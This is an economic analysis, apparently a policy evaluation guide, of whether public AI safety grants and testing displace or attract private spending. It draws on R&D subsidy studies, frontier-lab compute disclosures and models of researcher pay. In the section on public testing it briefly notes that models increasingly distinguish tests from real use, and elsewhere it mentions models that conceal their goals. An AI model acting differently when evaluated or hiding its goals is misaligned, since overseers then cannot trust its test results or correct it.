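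The grants themselves had large effects. About 4% of applicants later obtained private equity, and a grant raised that chance by 7 to 11.7 percentage points. Winners also filed more patents, hired more people and failed less often. Santoleri and colleagues had no data on research spending, so they could not estimate β. They found that companies invested more, but their measure includes all additions to fixed assets, including those bought with the grant, so it could rise even with some crowding out.

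The programme also offered first-stage grants of €50,000, which didn't help the companies that won them. Howell found that small American grants worked and large ones didn't. Both sets of results fit the view that a company benefits most from the first sum large enough to prove its technology. The American Phase 1 grant was about three times larger than the European first-stage grant, probably enough to build and test something. Companies could apply directly for the large European grants, while the American Phase 2 grants went to companies that had already had one grant.

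### Matching grants in Israel

In Israel in the 1990s, the trade ministry usually paid half the cost of a research project and the company paid the other half. If the project succeeded commercially, the company repaid the grant through royalties. Lach showed in a working paper how the effect of such a grant depends on what the company would have done without it.

Suppose a project costs $100,000 and the government pays $50,000. If the company would not otherwise have started the project, its own research spending rises by $50,000, and β is +1. If it would have paid for the whole project anyway, its own spending falls by $50,000, and β is −1. To generalise, let λ be the share of the cost that the government pays and p the share of supported projects, by value, that would have gone ahead without it. As long as the company's other projects don't change, the average works out as

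additionality = 1 + β = (1 − p) / λ

This formula explains much of the variation between programmes. SBIR pays the whole cost, so λ is 1 and β equals −p. β cannot rise above zero unless the grant leads the company or its investors to do something more. The SME Instrument usually paid 70%, so even if every project were new, β would be 1/0.7 − 1 = +0.43. In Israel the maximum was +1. A β of +0.2 from a matching programme and a β of −0.2 from SBIR could therefore come from companies that behave in the same way. With p at 0.2, SBIR's β would be −0.2, and with p at 0.4, Israel's would be +0.2, even though the Israeli grants would have paid for more projects that needed no help.

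Lach estimated in a working paper that each dollar of subsidy led companies to spend 41 cents more of their own money on research in the long run. That corresponds to p of about 0.3 in the formula, so companies would have done roughly 30% of the subsidised work anyway.

The published version, *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?* (Lach, 2002), is less certain. It estimates an average gain of 0.23 shekels of private research per shekel of subsidy, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Small companies spent 11 extra shekels of their own on research for each shekel they received. Large companies seemed to cut their spending, though that result could be due to chance. The average mostly reflects large companies because they received most of the money.

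Matching alone cannot explain a β of +11, because it can add at most one shekel per shekel of subsidy. The rest would have to come from other projects. A subsidy that pays for a laboratory makes later projects cheaper, and Lach lists this among the reasons a company might expand. Or the small companies that won subsidies may have been about to grow quickly anyway. The estimate is evidence that small companies respond more than large ones, but it is weaker evidence of how much more.

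A grant can also displace a company's other projects. Suppose a company has enough engineers for only one $1 million project. It wins a $500,000 subsidy for a new $1 million project and drops the one it was paying for itself. Its own spending falls from $1 million to $500,000, so β is −1, even though the subsidised project would never have existed without the grant. Lach thought this might matter in Israel, where high-tech companies were short of scientists and engineers. A company can also use the money it saves on one project to start another that it could not previously afford, in which case its own spending does not fall.

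### Turning an elasticity into dollars

The most optimistic recent estimates come from defence. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, reported that a 10% increase in government-funded research leads to a 5% to 6% increase in private research. They used data on 26 industries in rich countries from 1987 to 2009, and on thousands of French companies from 1980 to 2015.

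Their instrumental variable relies on governments raising and cutting military research for reasons that have little to do with business. American defence research rose from 0.45% of GDP in 2001 to 0.59% in 2008, after the September 11 attacks and during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Aerospace always gets a large share of defence research money and textiles hardly any, so a rise in the national budget gives aerospace much more public money, whatever its own prospects. For each industry, country and year, the instrument is the national defence research budget multiplied by the industry's expected share.

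A war may also lead companies to do more research because they expect more orders for aircraft. Moretti and colleagues checked this by looking at military spending on equipment and wages rather than on research. That spending did not predict private research, which suggests that expected orders did not explain the result.

Converting an elasticity to β means multiplying it by the ratio of private to public spending, so an elasticity of 0.5 equals 50 cents per dollar only when the two are equal. Suppose an industry has $100 million each of public and private research money. If public money rises 10%, or $10 million, private money rises 5%, or $5 million, so β is 5/10 = +0.50. With $500 million of private money, the 5% rise is $25 million, and β is 25/10 = +2.50. The elasticity is the same in both cases, but each public dollar brings in five times as much private money in the second.

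Moretti and colleagues made several such conversions in their working paper, and they show how far apart the answers can be:

| Setting | Elasticity | Private dollars per public dollar | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal public and private spending | 0.5 | 1 | +0.50 |
| Five times as much private spending | 0.5 | 5 | +2.50 |
| American aerospace, 2002 | 0.518 | 1.2 | +0.64 |
| French companies, at the average | 0.119 | about 7 | +0.85 |
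| Industries in rich countries, at the average | 0.518 | about 12 | +6 |

The averages of 12 and 7 are inferred from their dollar figures. American aerospace had $5.3 billion of private research money and $4.3 billion of public money, so the same elasticity that gives $6 of private research per public dollar in the average industry gives only 64 cents there. Reporters and lobbyists often mistake the elasticity for a dollar amount. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021), from a Washington think tank, said that each dollar of American defence research leads to 52 cents of private research. It seems to have treated the elasticity of 0.518 as 52 cents, which would be correct only if public and private spending were equal.

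The table also shows that the headline figure of 5% to 6% is for industries. For an individual French company, a 10% rise in subsidies brought only 1.2% more private research, and the margin of error includes zero. Industries may respond more because one company's publicly funded research prompts its rivals to do more of their own. If so, a study that follows only the companies with grants will miss part of the benefit. The effect may also cross borders, since private research rose when governments of countries with similar technology spent more. An evaluation that counts only British private spending could miss some of the response.

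The industry elasticity doesn't carry over directly to AI safety. Philanthropies plan to commit about $1,780 million to the field in 2026. If public funding were $161 million, the size of the British pledge, the ratio of private to public funding would be 11, and an elasticity of 0.518 would give a β of +5.7, meaning each public dollar would bring in almost six more from foundations. This calculation is wrong because it assumes that the same percentage rise in public funding always produces the same percentage rise in private funding, however small the starting amount. Under that assumption, raising public funding from $1 to $2 would increase private funding by 43%. An elasticity can be a good summary of industries where governments have paid for research for decades, but not of a field where public money is new.

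Even where the conversion is sound, it measures spending, not the amount of research done. In the industry data, research jobs grew considerably more than researchers' pay when public money increased, so most of the extra spending seems to have bought more research. But that comparison does not use the instrument, and the estimates for jobs that do use it were too imprecise to confirm the result.

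### What the meta-analyses find

In a 2016 meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, Dimos and Pugh statistically combined the results of 52 company-level studies published since 2000. They rejected the idea that subsidies crowd out private research, but they found no substantial crowding in either, so β is close to zero on average. The studies disagree a great deal. Ugur and Trushin point out that more than 40% of the estimates in that collection show either crowding out or no effect.

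A later analysis, by Dimos, Pugh and colleagues (2022), in *The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies*, found that each extra public dollar leads companies to spend 7.5 cents more of their own on research. It used 347 estimates of the effect of subsidies from 25 studies. The studies measure the effect in different units, so the analysis converts each result to a partial correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely subsidies and private research move together when other factors are held fixed. The formula is

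partial correlation = t / √(t² + df)

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error (its margin of uncertainty) and df is roughly the number of observations. A study with t = 2 and df = 396 has a partial correlation of 2/√400 = 0.10.

The next step is to correct for publication bias. Researchers and journals tend to prefer statistically significant results, which usually means estimates at least twice their standard errors. Suppose subsidies have no effect and journals publish only significant positive results. A small study with a standard error of 0.10 would be published only if its estimate were at least 0.20 by chance, and a large study with a standard error of 0.02 only if its estimate were at least 0.04. The simple average of the two published estimates would be at least 0.12, although the true effect is zero.

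The exaggeration leaves a trace, because imprecise studies report larger effects than precise ones. Dimos and colleagues therefore fit a line through all the results:

reported effect = true effect + bias × standard error

In the example, the line through the two points has a slope of 2, which measures the bias. The line's value at a standard error of zero is what a perfectly precise study would find. Here that value is zero, which correctly indicates no effect. The full analysis also gives more weight to precise estimates, keeps any one study from dominating because it reports many results, and accounts for differences in the companies and methods.

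For subsidies, they found a small to modest bias towards positive results in three of their four versions of the analysis, and this bias has grown over time. They suspect that journals once favoured evidence of crowding out because it was novel, and later came to favour positive results instead. After correcting for the bias, they still found a positive effect, with a partial correlation between 0.025 and 0.051. By the usual guidelines, anything below 0.07 is small.

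Studies with better methods also found smaller effects. This was true of studies that compared changes over time in companies with and without subsidies, and of studies limited to companies that already did some research. Studies that ignored selection found larger effects. An unusually large β from a simple comparison of winners and losers is therefore more likely to reflect the kind of company that wins grants than the effect of the grants.

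The 7.5-cent figure comes from a much smaller part of the evidence, 32 estimates from six subsidy studies that report elasticities. The corrected elasticity is about 0.015. Public support in these studies averaged about a fifth of the companies' own research spending, so the ratio of private to public money is about 5, and 0.015 × 5 = 0.075. The result depends on allowing both the effect and the bias to change over time. Without that, the elasticity falls to 0.003, the same figure Dimos and Pugh found earlier, and the gain is only 1.5 cents. The difference matters little to a government, which gets either $1.075 or $1.015 of research for each dollar.

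The gap between these figures and the French one is more important. At the same ratio of 5, the French elasticity of 0.119 would bring in 60 cents. The instrument may explain part of the difference. It corrects for errors in the subsidy data, which bias ordinary estimates towards zero, and for governments' habit of supporting struggling companies, which makes subsidies look less effective. But the French estimate is only about 1.7 times its standard error, and the correction for publication bias is designed to discount large but imprecise estimates. If nothing else is known about an ordinary company, a β slightly above zero is the safer assumption. The best estimate for Norwegian companies, +0.15, is also in that range.

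### How the size of the grant changes the result

The same grant can have opposite effects on two companies if it is small relative to one research budget and large relative to the other. *The impact of policy support on firms’ innovation outcomes and business performance* (Becker, 2019) reviews the evidence and describes an inverted U, in which low and especially middling levels of support lead companies to spend more of their own money on research, while very high levels crowd out that spending.

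Lach's formula helps to explain the curve. As the government's share of a project rises from half to the whole cost, the highest possible β falls from +1 to zero. A large grant also takes up more of a company's engineers. A company that spends $5 million a year on research can probably use a $500,000 grant to add a project without much disruption, but one that spends $500,000 a year would have to double its research at once. If the smaller company can't hire quickly, it will put its existing staff on the government's project and stop its own.

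Crowding out is limited, though, because a company can't withdraw more private money than it would have spent without the grant. If the second company received $2 million instead, and would have spent only $500,000 of private money without the grant, β could not be lower than −500/2,000 = −0.25. Full crowding out is possible only if the company would otherwise have spent at least as much private money as the grant provides. A large company can easily meet that condition, but a start-up that nobody wants to finance would struggle to.

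Becker also concluded that small companies respond most strongly, because they are more likely to be short of finance, but the evidence on company size is mixed. Dimos and colleagues found weak evidence that subsidies work less well for small companies. Moretti and colleagues found that small French companies increased their own research less than large ones did, though that estimate is imprecise and does not use the instrument.

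A company's shortage of finance seems to matter more than its size. In Howell's data, grants helped most when companies were youngest, when technologies were immature (solar and wind power rather than coal and gas), and when venture capital was scarce. The European grants had larger effects in industries that depend more on outside finance, and in poorer countries and regions. A small company that already has eager investors is unlike the companies that benefited most in these studies.

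### Which AI safety companies resemble the ones in the studies

Evaluation and assurance start-ups are the closest match. They build and sell tests of what AI models can do, tools for finding security flaws, or audits that customers can rely on. The typical applicant to the European programme was five years old and had eight employees, which would not be unusual for such a company. Investors have a similar problem, because they can't easily tell whether a new test for dangerous behaviour works until someone has built it and tried it on a real model. A grant that pays for that first trial could do what Phase 1 did for energy companies.

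The comparison is weakest on finance. The effect Howell found was larger when venture capital was scarce, and investors in 2026 are putting enormous sums into AI. If they also want to fund assurance, a start-up with a good idea could raise the money without a grant, and β would be closer to Wallsten's −1. But investors who back companies that build AI models may not back companies that check them. An assurance start-up may have few possible customers, and demand may depend on rules that governments have not yet written. Before assuming that grants would attract investors, an evaluator should find out how often such start-ups fail to raise money for work that experts consider sound.

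When a grant crowds in private money, venture capital is more likely than philanthropic money to be new to AI safety. A foundation that backs one safety group may take the money from another, but a venture fund that invests in an assurance start-up would probably otherwise have bought shares in an ordinary software company. However, a start-up with investors has to grow, so it may spend the new money on sales or on turning its testing tools into a general product for software developers. Only the money spent on safety research counts towards β. In the earlier calculation, β would be about +0.32 instead of nearly +1 if a third of the $144,000 went to safety research.

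Some start-ups may have a philanthropy such as Coefficient Giving among their investors. If such a start-up wins a public grant, the philanthropy's reaction will depend on its funding bar and its staff's time, as it would with a nonprofit. Studies of venture capital provide little evidence about that reaction.

Established companies that add an AI testing department, such as listed cybersecurity firms, look more like Wallsten's sample or Lach's large companies. They have cash and will probably build a testing service anyway if customers want one. That makes p high in Lach's formula, and a government that paid the full cost would mostly be saving their shareholders money.

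Frontier companies don't resemble any of these groups. SBIR and the SME Instrument both exclude companies as large as these, and even Lach's large manufacturers received subsidies that were a meaningful part of a project's budget. The Alignment Project's first round totalled £27 million, or about $36 million, which is 0.04% of the $93.5 billion that Anthropic raised when it listed its shares in November. A grant that small can't relieve a shortage of finance, and a company with its own laboratories doesn't need a grant to build a prototype. The military contractors in the defence data are also large, but the government supplied nearly half of the money for research in American aerospace and buys much of what the industry makes. Frontier companies earn most of their money from other customers, so the large β in the defence study is no reason to expect them to add to a public grant.

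## Judge whether frontier companies would cut their own safety spending

If a government pays academics to improve training methods, or hires its own staff to test new models, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI may conclude that they can do less of that work, even if they receive none of the money. Their safety budgets are probably so large that a modest cut would cancel out a public programme, and outsiders would struggle to notice the cut.

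### What the companies disclose

Frontier companies do not report safety spending separately in their accounts, and the best available figure covers computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that the company relied on best-effort labels for that one week. Anthropic also warned that the share understates the effort because safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

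The 6% share can still give a rough idea of scale. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to its filing for the stock market listing. Epoch AI estimated that about 60% of its 2025 compute spending went to research and development. If that still held, safety computing would cost $5,560 million × 0.6 × 0.06, or about $200 million a quarter and $800 million a year, before salaries. This estimate could easily be wrong by half in either direction. But if it is roughly right, Anthropic alone could offset the whole British pledge of $161 million by cutting its safety computing by a fifth for a year.

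Staff figures are less reliable, and some come from people who have left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in 2024 that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked there on the long-term risks of AI remained. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counted publications and found that safety's share was falling at Anthropic, but it gave every publication equal weight. A commenter on the post objected that companies rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable, so nobody outside can calculate the share.

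Companies publish more about their procedures than about their budgets. Twelve of them issued or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised the White House that they would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and let independent auditors assess their controls. Gan observes that this accord doesn't set an amount of computing power for safety. Anthropic has promised more than most companies. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), it promised to report on its progress every year, and in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it said it would give outside evaluators access to internal data.

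Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job and publish how much computing went to each use. They think robust auditing could limit the error in those figures to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. An error of that size would be about as large as Anthropic's entire safety share, though the two percentages may not refer to the same total. The system might detect a company that stopped safety research, but probably not one that cut it by a fifth.

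In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligent systems. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after the team's two leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Competition and internal disputes probably explain these events better than public funding, which was tiny at the time.

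### Why companies pay for safety work

How a company would react to public research depends on why it does its own. Much safety work makes products usable. A chatbot that invents refund policies costs its operator money, and the company that fixes this will win customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that competition gives companies good reason to prevent frequent, small accidents. Free public research on such problems would save a company some money, but its rivals could use the research too, so a company that wants an advantage would still have to improve on the published method.

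Companies also have a reason to spend on safety because they want to avoid paying damages. That reason is weaker if a court might treat a public test as proof that a company took enough care. It also depends on how much the company has to lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* found that the largest listed technology companies could survive a $20 billion claim but that some AI start-ups might not. A company that a smaller claim would bankrupt has less reason to prevent the largest accidents. Anthropic's stock market listing has given it more to lose.

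Companies would find it harder to hand over safety work that the law requires. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. A public laboratory can make this cheaper by publishing good tests, but the duty stays with the company unless the law allows a public test to satisfy it. The legal requirement therefore sets a minimum for private spending.

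Concern for reputation could raise or lower companies' safety spending. A company that advertises its caution benefits when a credible public body publishes results that customers can compare. But a serious accident at one company would damage the whole industry, so each company has some reason to leave prevention to its competitors or the state.

Finally, companies do some research mainly because everyone will benefit, such as work on controlling systems far more capable than today's. This spending most resembles philanthropy, so the neutrality theorem's reasoning applies, and executives who fund it because somebody must may stop once a government does. Competition also rewards this work least, because preventing a rare catastrophe rarely gives a company a reliable advantage over its rivals. The spending most vulnerable to crowding out is therefore probably a small part of company budgets,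 though no company publishes the breakdown that would confirm this.

### What public work could replace

Public researchers can most easily take over the design of safety tests. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists which of 105 research areas would most reduce severe harm and make measurable progress with an extra $10 million over two years. Six of the ten highest-ranked areas concerned better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking or deceiving people. The ranking is a rough guide, because only 53 of the 515 people invited took part and most of the top areas had only three or four raters. If the ranking is right, a government could cheaply produce tests that every company would otherwise have to develop. Companies might then spend less on designing tests, but having several of them develop the same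 test wastes money.

Running the tests is different, because companies control access to models before release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk that its models could automate research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the models had reached the top of most of the tests Anthropic used for this, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees. A public tester without access to those employees and their work could not have reached the same judgement. Testing is also getting harder, since models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report. If each model needs more testing than a company can do, public testers will add to its work instead of replacing it.

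People disagree about how much of the remaining research could move outside companies. Anthropic maintains that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* describes the opposing view, that researchers can do much or most of the important work with theory or with old models such as GPT-2. If Anthropic is right, public researchers without access cannot replace companies' work on unreleased models, and crowding out is limited. If the other view is right, public money can fund most kinds of safety research, and companies could leave more of it to others. Anthropic has an interest in its position, which justifies building frontier models, but some behaviour does appear only in the most capable systems.

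Some work has to happen inside the company whichever view is correct. The specialists in the survey rated several kinds of security engineering as highly important, including controlling who can access a model and protecting its supply chain, but thought $10 million was too little to make much progress. A government could fund university research into better methods, but the researchers could not secure a company's servers themselves.

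### A model of who pays

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses the safety spending that markets reward. In the paper's setup, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the model gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost and the provider does not. Both the provider and the agencies can make such accidents rarer by paying for more training data.

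The provider moves first and decides how much to invest in safety. It then negotiates an access fee with each agency, after which each agency decides how much extra safety training to buy and how much to sell. The provider gains from safety because agencies will pay more for a model that causes less trouble. If n is the provider's investment in data and k is an agency's own, then

safety level = k + n^ρ

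where ρ is between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data helps an agency less than data from its own customers would. Each agency has a target level K, at which another unit of safety would cost as much as it saves. It buys whatever the provider has not supplied:

k = K − n^ρ, or zero if the provider has already reached K

The provider's safety work therefore displaces the agencies' own, unit for unit, until they stop investing.

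Competing agencies choose a higher target K than they would if they maximised their joint profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Suppose there are four agencies, their services are halfway between unrelated and identical, and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. Tsoy's formulas then give a target 41% above the industry's most profitable level. The level that is best for the agencies, the provider and their customers together is 50% above it, so competition closes most of the gap. But adding agencies does not always help, because it lowers each one's profit and therefore the amount each will spend. The provider may also invest too little, because the agencies keep part of the gain from safer models when they negotiate the fee.

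In Tsoy's model, a government's minimum safety standard never lowers total investment, but a very strict one could make the provider leave the market. Higher fines for accidents raise investment and reduce profits. A subsidy to the agencies raises the safety level if they are already investing. A subsidy to the provider raises it only if the agencies invest nothing, since otherwise they cut back until the level returns to K.

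### Would public research lower the provider's own spending?

Tsoy does not model research that a government publishes, so the calculations here go beyond the paper. Public research could enter the model as free data, which would leave the provider less to do, or as a better method, which would lower the cost of the provider's work. In this example, ρ is 0.5, each of four agencies aims for a safety level of 30, and a unit of safety costs an agency $1 million. The provider and the agencies have equal bargaining power, and the provider charges a subscription. If the provider's data costs $0.1 million a unit, it buys 100 units, which contribute 100^0.5 = 10 to the safety level, and each agency pays for the other 20.

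| Public research | Provider spends | Four agencies spend | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10m | $80m | 30 |
| Supplies 50 units of free data | $5m | $80m | 30 |
| Halves the cost of the provider's data | $20m | $40m | 30 |

A provider given free data still wants 100 units in total, so it buys 50 fewer and saves $5 million. If the data also cost the government $5 million, β is −1. A better method makes the provider want more data. At half the price, it buys four times as much and spends $10 million more, because it recovers part of the agencies' savings through higher fees. But the agencies cut their spending by $40 million, so total private spending falls by $30 million and the safety level does not change.

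The result is different if the agencies do no safety training, which is probably common among small businesses that use a model without modifying it. Halving the cost of the provider's data then raises the safety level by 26%, assuming again that doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. The provider spends 21% less because it needs less money to reach the higher level. Private spending falls even though the models become safer, so judging this programme by β alone would understate its benefit.

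These results should not be applied to all safety research, because Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only errors such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which customers notice and pay to avoid. A public programme that repeats work on these errors would probably displace private money. Providers earn few extra fees from research on AI systems that escape human control, so they may have little market-driven spending on it to withdraw. They could still cut spending that they do for other reasons, which the model does not cover.

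### What else the company could do with the computing power

A company that needs less safety research can use more of its computing power for other work. In Gan's model, a company starts by using 5% of its computing power for safety research, 45% for customers and 50% for capability research, which makes models more powerful. In the scenario, the company takes 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts.

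If the company takes computing power for safety from its customers, they lose services immediately but new models arrive on time. If the company takes it from capability research, every later model is delayed, and customers wait longer for the computing power that the company could give them when that research ends. Each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end of the 18 months by about three days. Halving capability research's share causes a delay of only about four months, partly because the company's total computing power keeps growing.

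Gan compares the two sources by how much they reduce the risk of catastrophe for a given loss to customers. Under the model's starting assumptions, capability research is the better source by this measure once it uses more than 64% of the company's computing power. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, but that includes free users and the company's internal use, so research's share could be below 64%.

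In this model a regulator chooses the shares and the company has no aims, so the model does not predict how Anthropic would respond to a grant programme. Gan does infer something about Anthropic's aims from its filing. Customers have historically wanted more computing power than the company could supply, yet it keeps most of its capacity for other uses. This suggests that it values extra computing power for research more than the revenue from selling it. If so, Anthropic has a stronger temptation to cut safety work than most philanthropies do, because that work competes with other research the company values very highly.

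Managers might also expect the cut to slow safety learning only slightly. Gan assumes that half of the company's safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the rest grows with the square root of the amount used. Reducing safety's share of computing power from 5% to 4% would then slow learning by only about 5%. Nobody has measured these returns, and safety work that also improves capabilities would be worth more to the company. But if managers expect similarly small losses, public results in the same area could easily persuade them to cut.

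### How drug companies use public science

The evidence from other industries is more encouraging. In a 2019 article in *The Review of Economic Studies*, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat estimated that an extra $10 million of NIH grants to a field of medical research led to a net increase of 2.7 patents by drug and biotechnology companies.

The NIH and drug companies both spend more on promising diseases, so Azoulay and colleagues relied on a quirk in how the NIH chooses grants. Committees of scientists score proposals, and the NIH ranks each proposal against others that the same committee has reviewed. The institutes for particular diseases then fund proposals largely in order of rank, so one of two equally good proposals can miss out because it faced stronger competition in its committee. Some research areas receive more money through this kind of luck,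 and they compared private patenting in those areas with patenting in less lucky areas.

Patenting rose because basic findings gave companies new things to develop, which suggests that public and private research are complements. If companies had used public research only to save money, patenting should not have risen. But patents measure output, and companies could have produced more of them with the same budget, so the estimate is not a β.

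Whether the NIH result applies to AI safety depends on whether companies can profit from what they build on public results. A drug company that turns an academic discovery into a medicine gets a patent and years of high prices. Safety methods that improve products offer a similar reward. In 2017, researchers mostly at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training models on human judgements, and companies have refined it extensively since because it makes chatbots more useful. That research was privately funded, but it shows that free access to a safety method can lead companies to do more work on it. A published method for detecting a model that conceals its goals might lead to less follow-up work, because few customers would pay extra for it. The NIH result is therefore good evidence about general methods with commercial uses and weaker evidence about research on catastrophic risks.

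### Pointing to the state

Public testing raises a different worry, that a company could test less and cite the government's results if something went wrong. Marc Warner, who ran Faculty, a British AI company that worked with the UK's institute, argued in 2024 that the institute should set standards instead of doing all the testing itself. His main concern was that the institute could not keep up, but his argument also applies to incentives. If everyone expects the state to catch dangerous models, a company racing to release a model has less reason to look for problems.

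The law can strengthen this effect. In 2008, the US Supreme Court ruled that makers of medical devices that had passed the government's strictest review were largely protected from state lawsuits claiming the devices were unsafe. A year later, it refused similar protection to a drug company that relied on official approval of its label. In Tsoy's model, a legal shield would have the opposite effect of a fine. If it reduced the cost of accidents by a quarter, the agencies would lower their safety target by about 13%. This figure comes from extending the model and applies only to ordinary accidents.

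Medical regulation also shows how to keep public testing from replacing company testing. The US Food and Drug Administration mainly reviews trials that manufacturers run and pay for, so companies cannot win approval by leaving the testing to the state. The UK's AI Security Institute runs its own tests, which leaves more room for companies to cut theirs. But it does not license models, so a good result gives a company no formal protection. Its published findings can also embarrass a company that missed something, which gives companies a reason to test more.

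There is little direct evidence on which effect is larger. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites press reports of leading companies rushing tests for dangerous capabilities, or running them only after release, but attributes this to competition. The risk that companies would cut their own safety spending seems small while public testers only give advice and do not approve releases. It would grow considerably if courts or regulators began to accept a public test as proof that the company had done enough.

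## Check whether more money can hire more researchers

Public grants can also displace private research by raising researchers' pay, even if no philanthropy or company cuts its budget. Skilled researchers take years to train, so a grant holder who wants to hire one soon may have to outbid the researcher's current employer.

Studies that measure β in dollars can miss this. David and Hall modelled a market with a fixed number of researchers, in which the government hires as many as its budget allows and private employers hire the rest. When the government's budget grows, private employers always have fewer researchers, but their spending can rise or fall. Suppose 100 researchers earn $200,000 each, 90 of them in private jobs and 10 in public ones. The government then raises its budget enough to hire five more.

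- If private employers fight to keep their staff, pay might rise to $224,000. Private spending goes up by $1.04 million and public spending by $1.36 million, so β = +0.76.
- If private employers let people go easily, pay might rise only to $206,000. Private spending falls by $0.49 million and public spending rises by $1.09 million, so β = −0.45.

The same 100 people do the research either way, so the programme has added no research. An evaluator looking only at budgets would report strong crowding in at the higher pay and substantial crowding out at the lower pay.

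### How extra money splits between research and pay

Given more time, higher pay brings more people into a field. The supply elasticity, η, is the percentage rise in the number of researchers when pay rises by 1%. If all the money goes on salaries, spending is pay times the number of researchers, and when spending grows by a factor S

researchers grow by a factor S^(η/(1+η))

pay grows by a factor S^(1/(1+η))

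For a field that spends $100 million a year and receives 20% more, S is 1.2:

| Supply elasticity | More researchers | Higher pay | Extra research for $20m, at the old pay | What an unchanged private budget can hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 12.9% | $6.3m | 11.4% fewer |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% | $9.5m | 8.7% fewer |
| 2 | 12.9% | 6.3% | $12.9m | 5.9% fewer |

The last column shows the displacement that β leaves out. At an elasticity of 0.5, a foundation with an unchanged budget can pay for 11.4% fewer people.

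For small increases, the percentage rise in spending is about 1 + 1/η times the percentage rise in research, where η is the elasticity. At an elasticity of 2, a 15% rise in spending produces about a 10% rise in research.

### Goolsbee's estimate

The best-known evidence that the supply of researchers is tight comes from *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee 1998). Goolsbee compared federal research spending from 1968 to 1994 with the pay of American scientists and engineers, using data from the Current Population Survey, a large household survey. A 10% rise in federal spending raised their pay by about 2.2% in the short run, with a small margin of error. Because most research spending goes to salaries, he concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high.

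If an evaluation finds that a public dollar added $1.00 of research, a 30% overstatement means it actually added 77 cents, and a 50% overstatement means 67 cents. By the 1/η shortcut, overstatements of 30% to 50% correspond to supply elasticities of 3.3 to 2. Postrel (1999) wrote in a business magazine article, *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, that most of the money had gone to higher salaries, but these figures don't support a share that large.

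The short-run pay estimate points to a tighter market for researchers than the headline range. The federal share of American research spending fell from about 60% to 36% over the period, so 10% more federal money meant 3.6% to 6% more money in total if private budgets stayed the same. If all of it went on salaries, a 2.2% pay rise absorbed between 37% and 61% of the increase, which implies an elasticity of about 0.6 to 1.7. Some of the money went on equipment, so the true elasticity was probably somewhat higher.

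The differences between fields make it more likely that federal money caused the raises. Physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was close to defence, gained most. According to Postrel, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work mostly was not, saw no such gain. Goolsbee's example of the harm was a computer manufacturer with no federal contracts that had to pay its electrical engineers more because the Pentagon wanted them too. An AI safety nonprofit that never applies for a public grant could likewise have to pay its researchers more.

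David and Hall inferred from Goolsbee's results that the effect on pay falls by about half, to roughly 1% for each 10% increase in federal spending, once supply has had a few years to adjust. They also used his estimate to calculate that, in a country like the United States, public money would raise private spending in the short run only if the government's share of research was below about 22%. The government's share was well above that throughout the period, so their model predicted crowding out, but many American studies found the opposite. The model is therefore more useful as a warning than as a forecast. If the threshold applied to AI safety, the British pledge, at about 8% of this year's combined philanthropic and public money, would fall far below it. Private safety budgets could then rise after a public programme just because researchers had become more expensive.

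### Later estimates

Later studies mostly find a smaller version of the same effect. *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited* (Wolff and Reinthaler, 2008) used instrumental variables to compare subsidies, research spending and research jobs across rich countries. Subsidies raised business research spending by roughly 20% more than they raised research employment. In the working-paper version, the gap was 20% to 30%, which implies a supply elasticity of about 3 to 5. Employment also grew, by at least 1% in the long run for each percentage point added to the subsidy rate. This is more hopeful than Goolsbee's result, though more expensive equipment could also account for part of the gap between spending and jobs. Moretti and colleagues found a similar pattern in defence data, where research jobs grew considerably more than pay.

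Evidence from the Netherlands, however, suggests that the rise in pay can last. Lokshin and Mohnen (2013), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, studied a Dutch scheme that paid part of companies' research wages. A 10% increase in the proportion it covered raised researchers' pay by 2% in the short run and 2.4% in the long run. But their model assumes that employees share in their company's gains, and some of the rise may reflect bargaining inside companies rather than a shortage of researchers.

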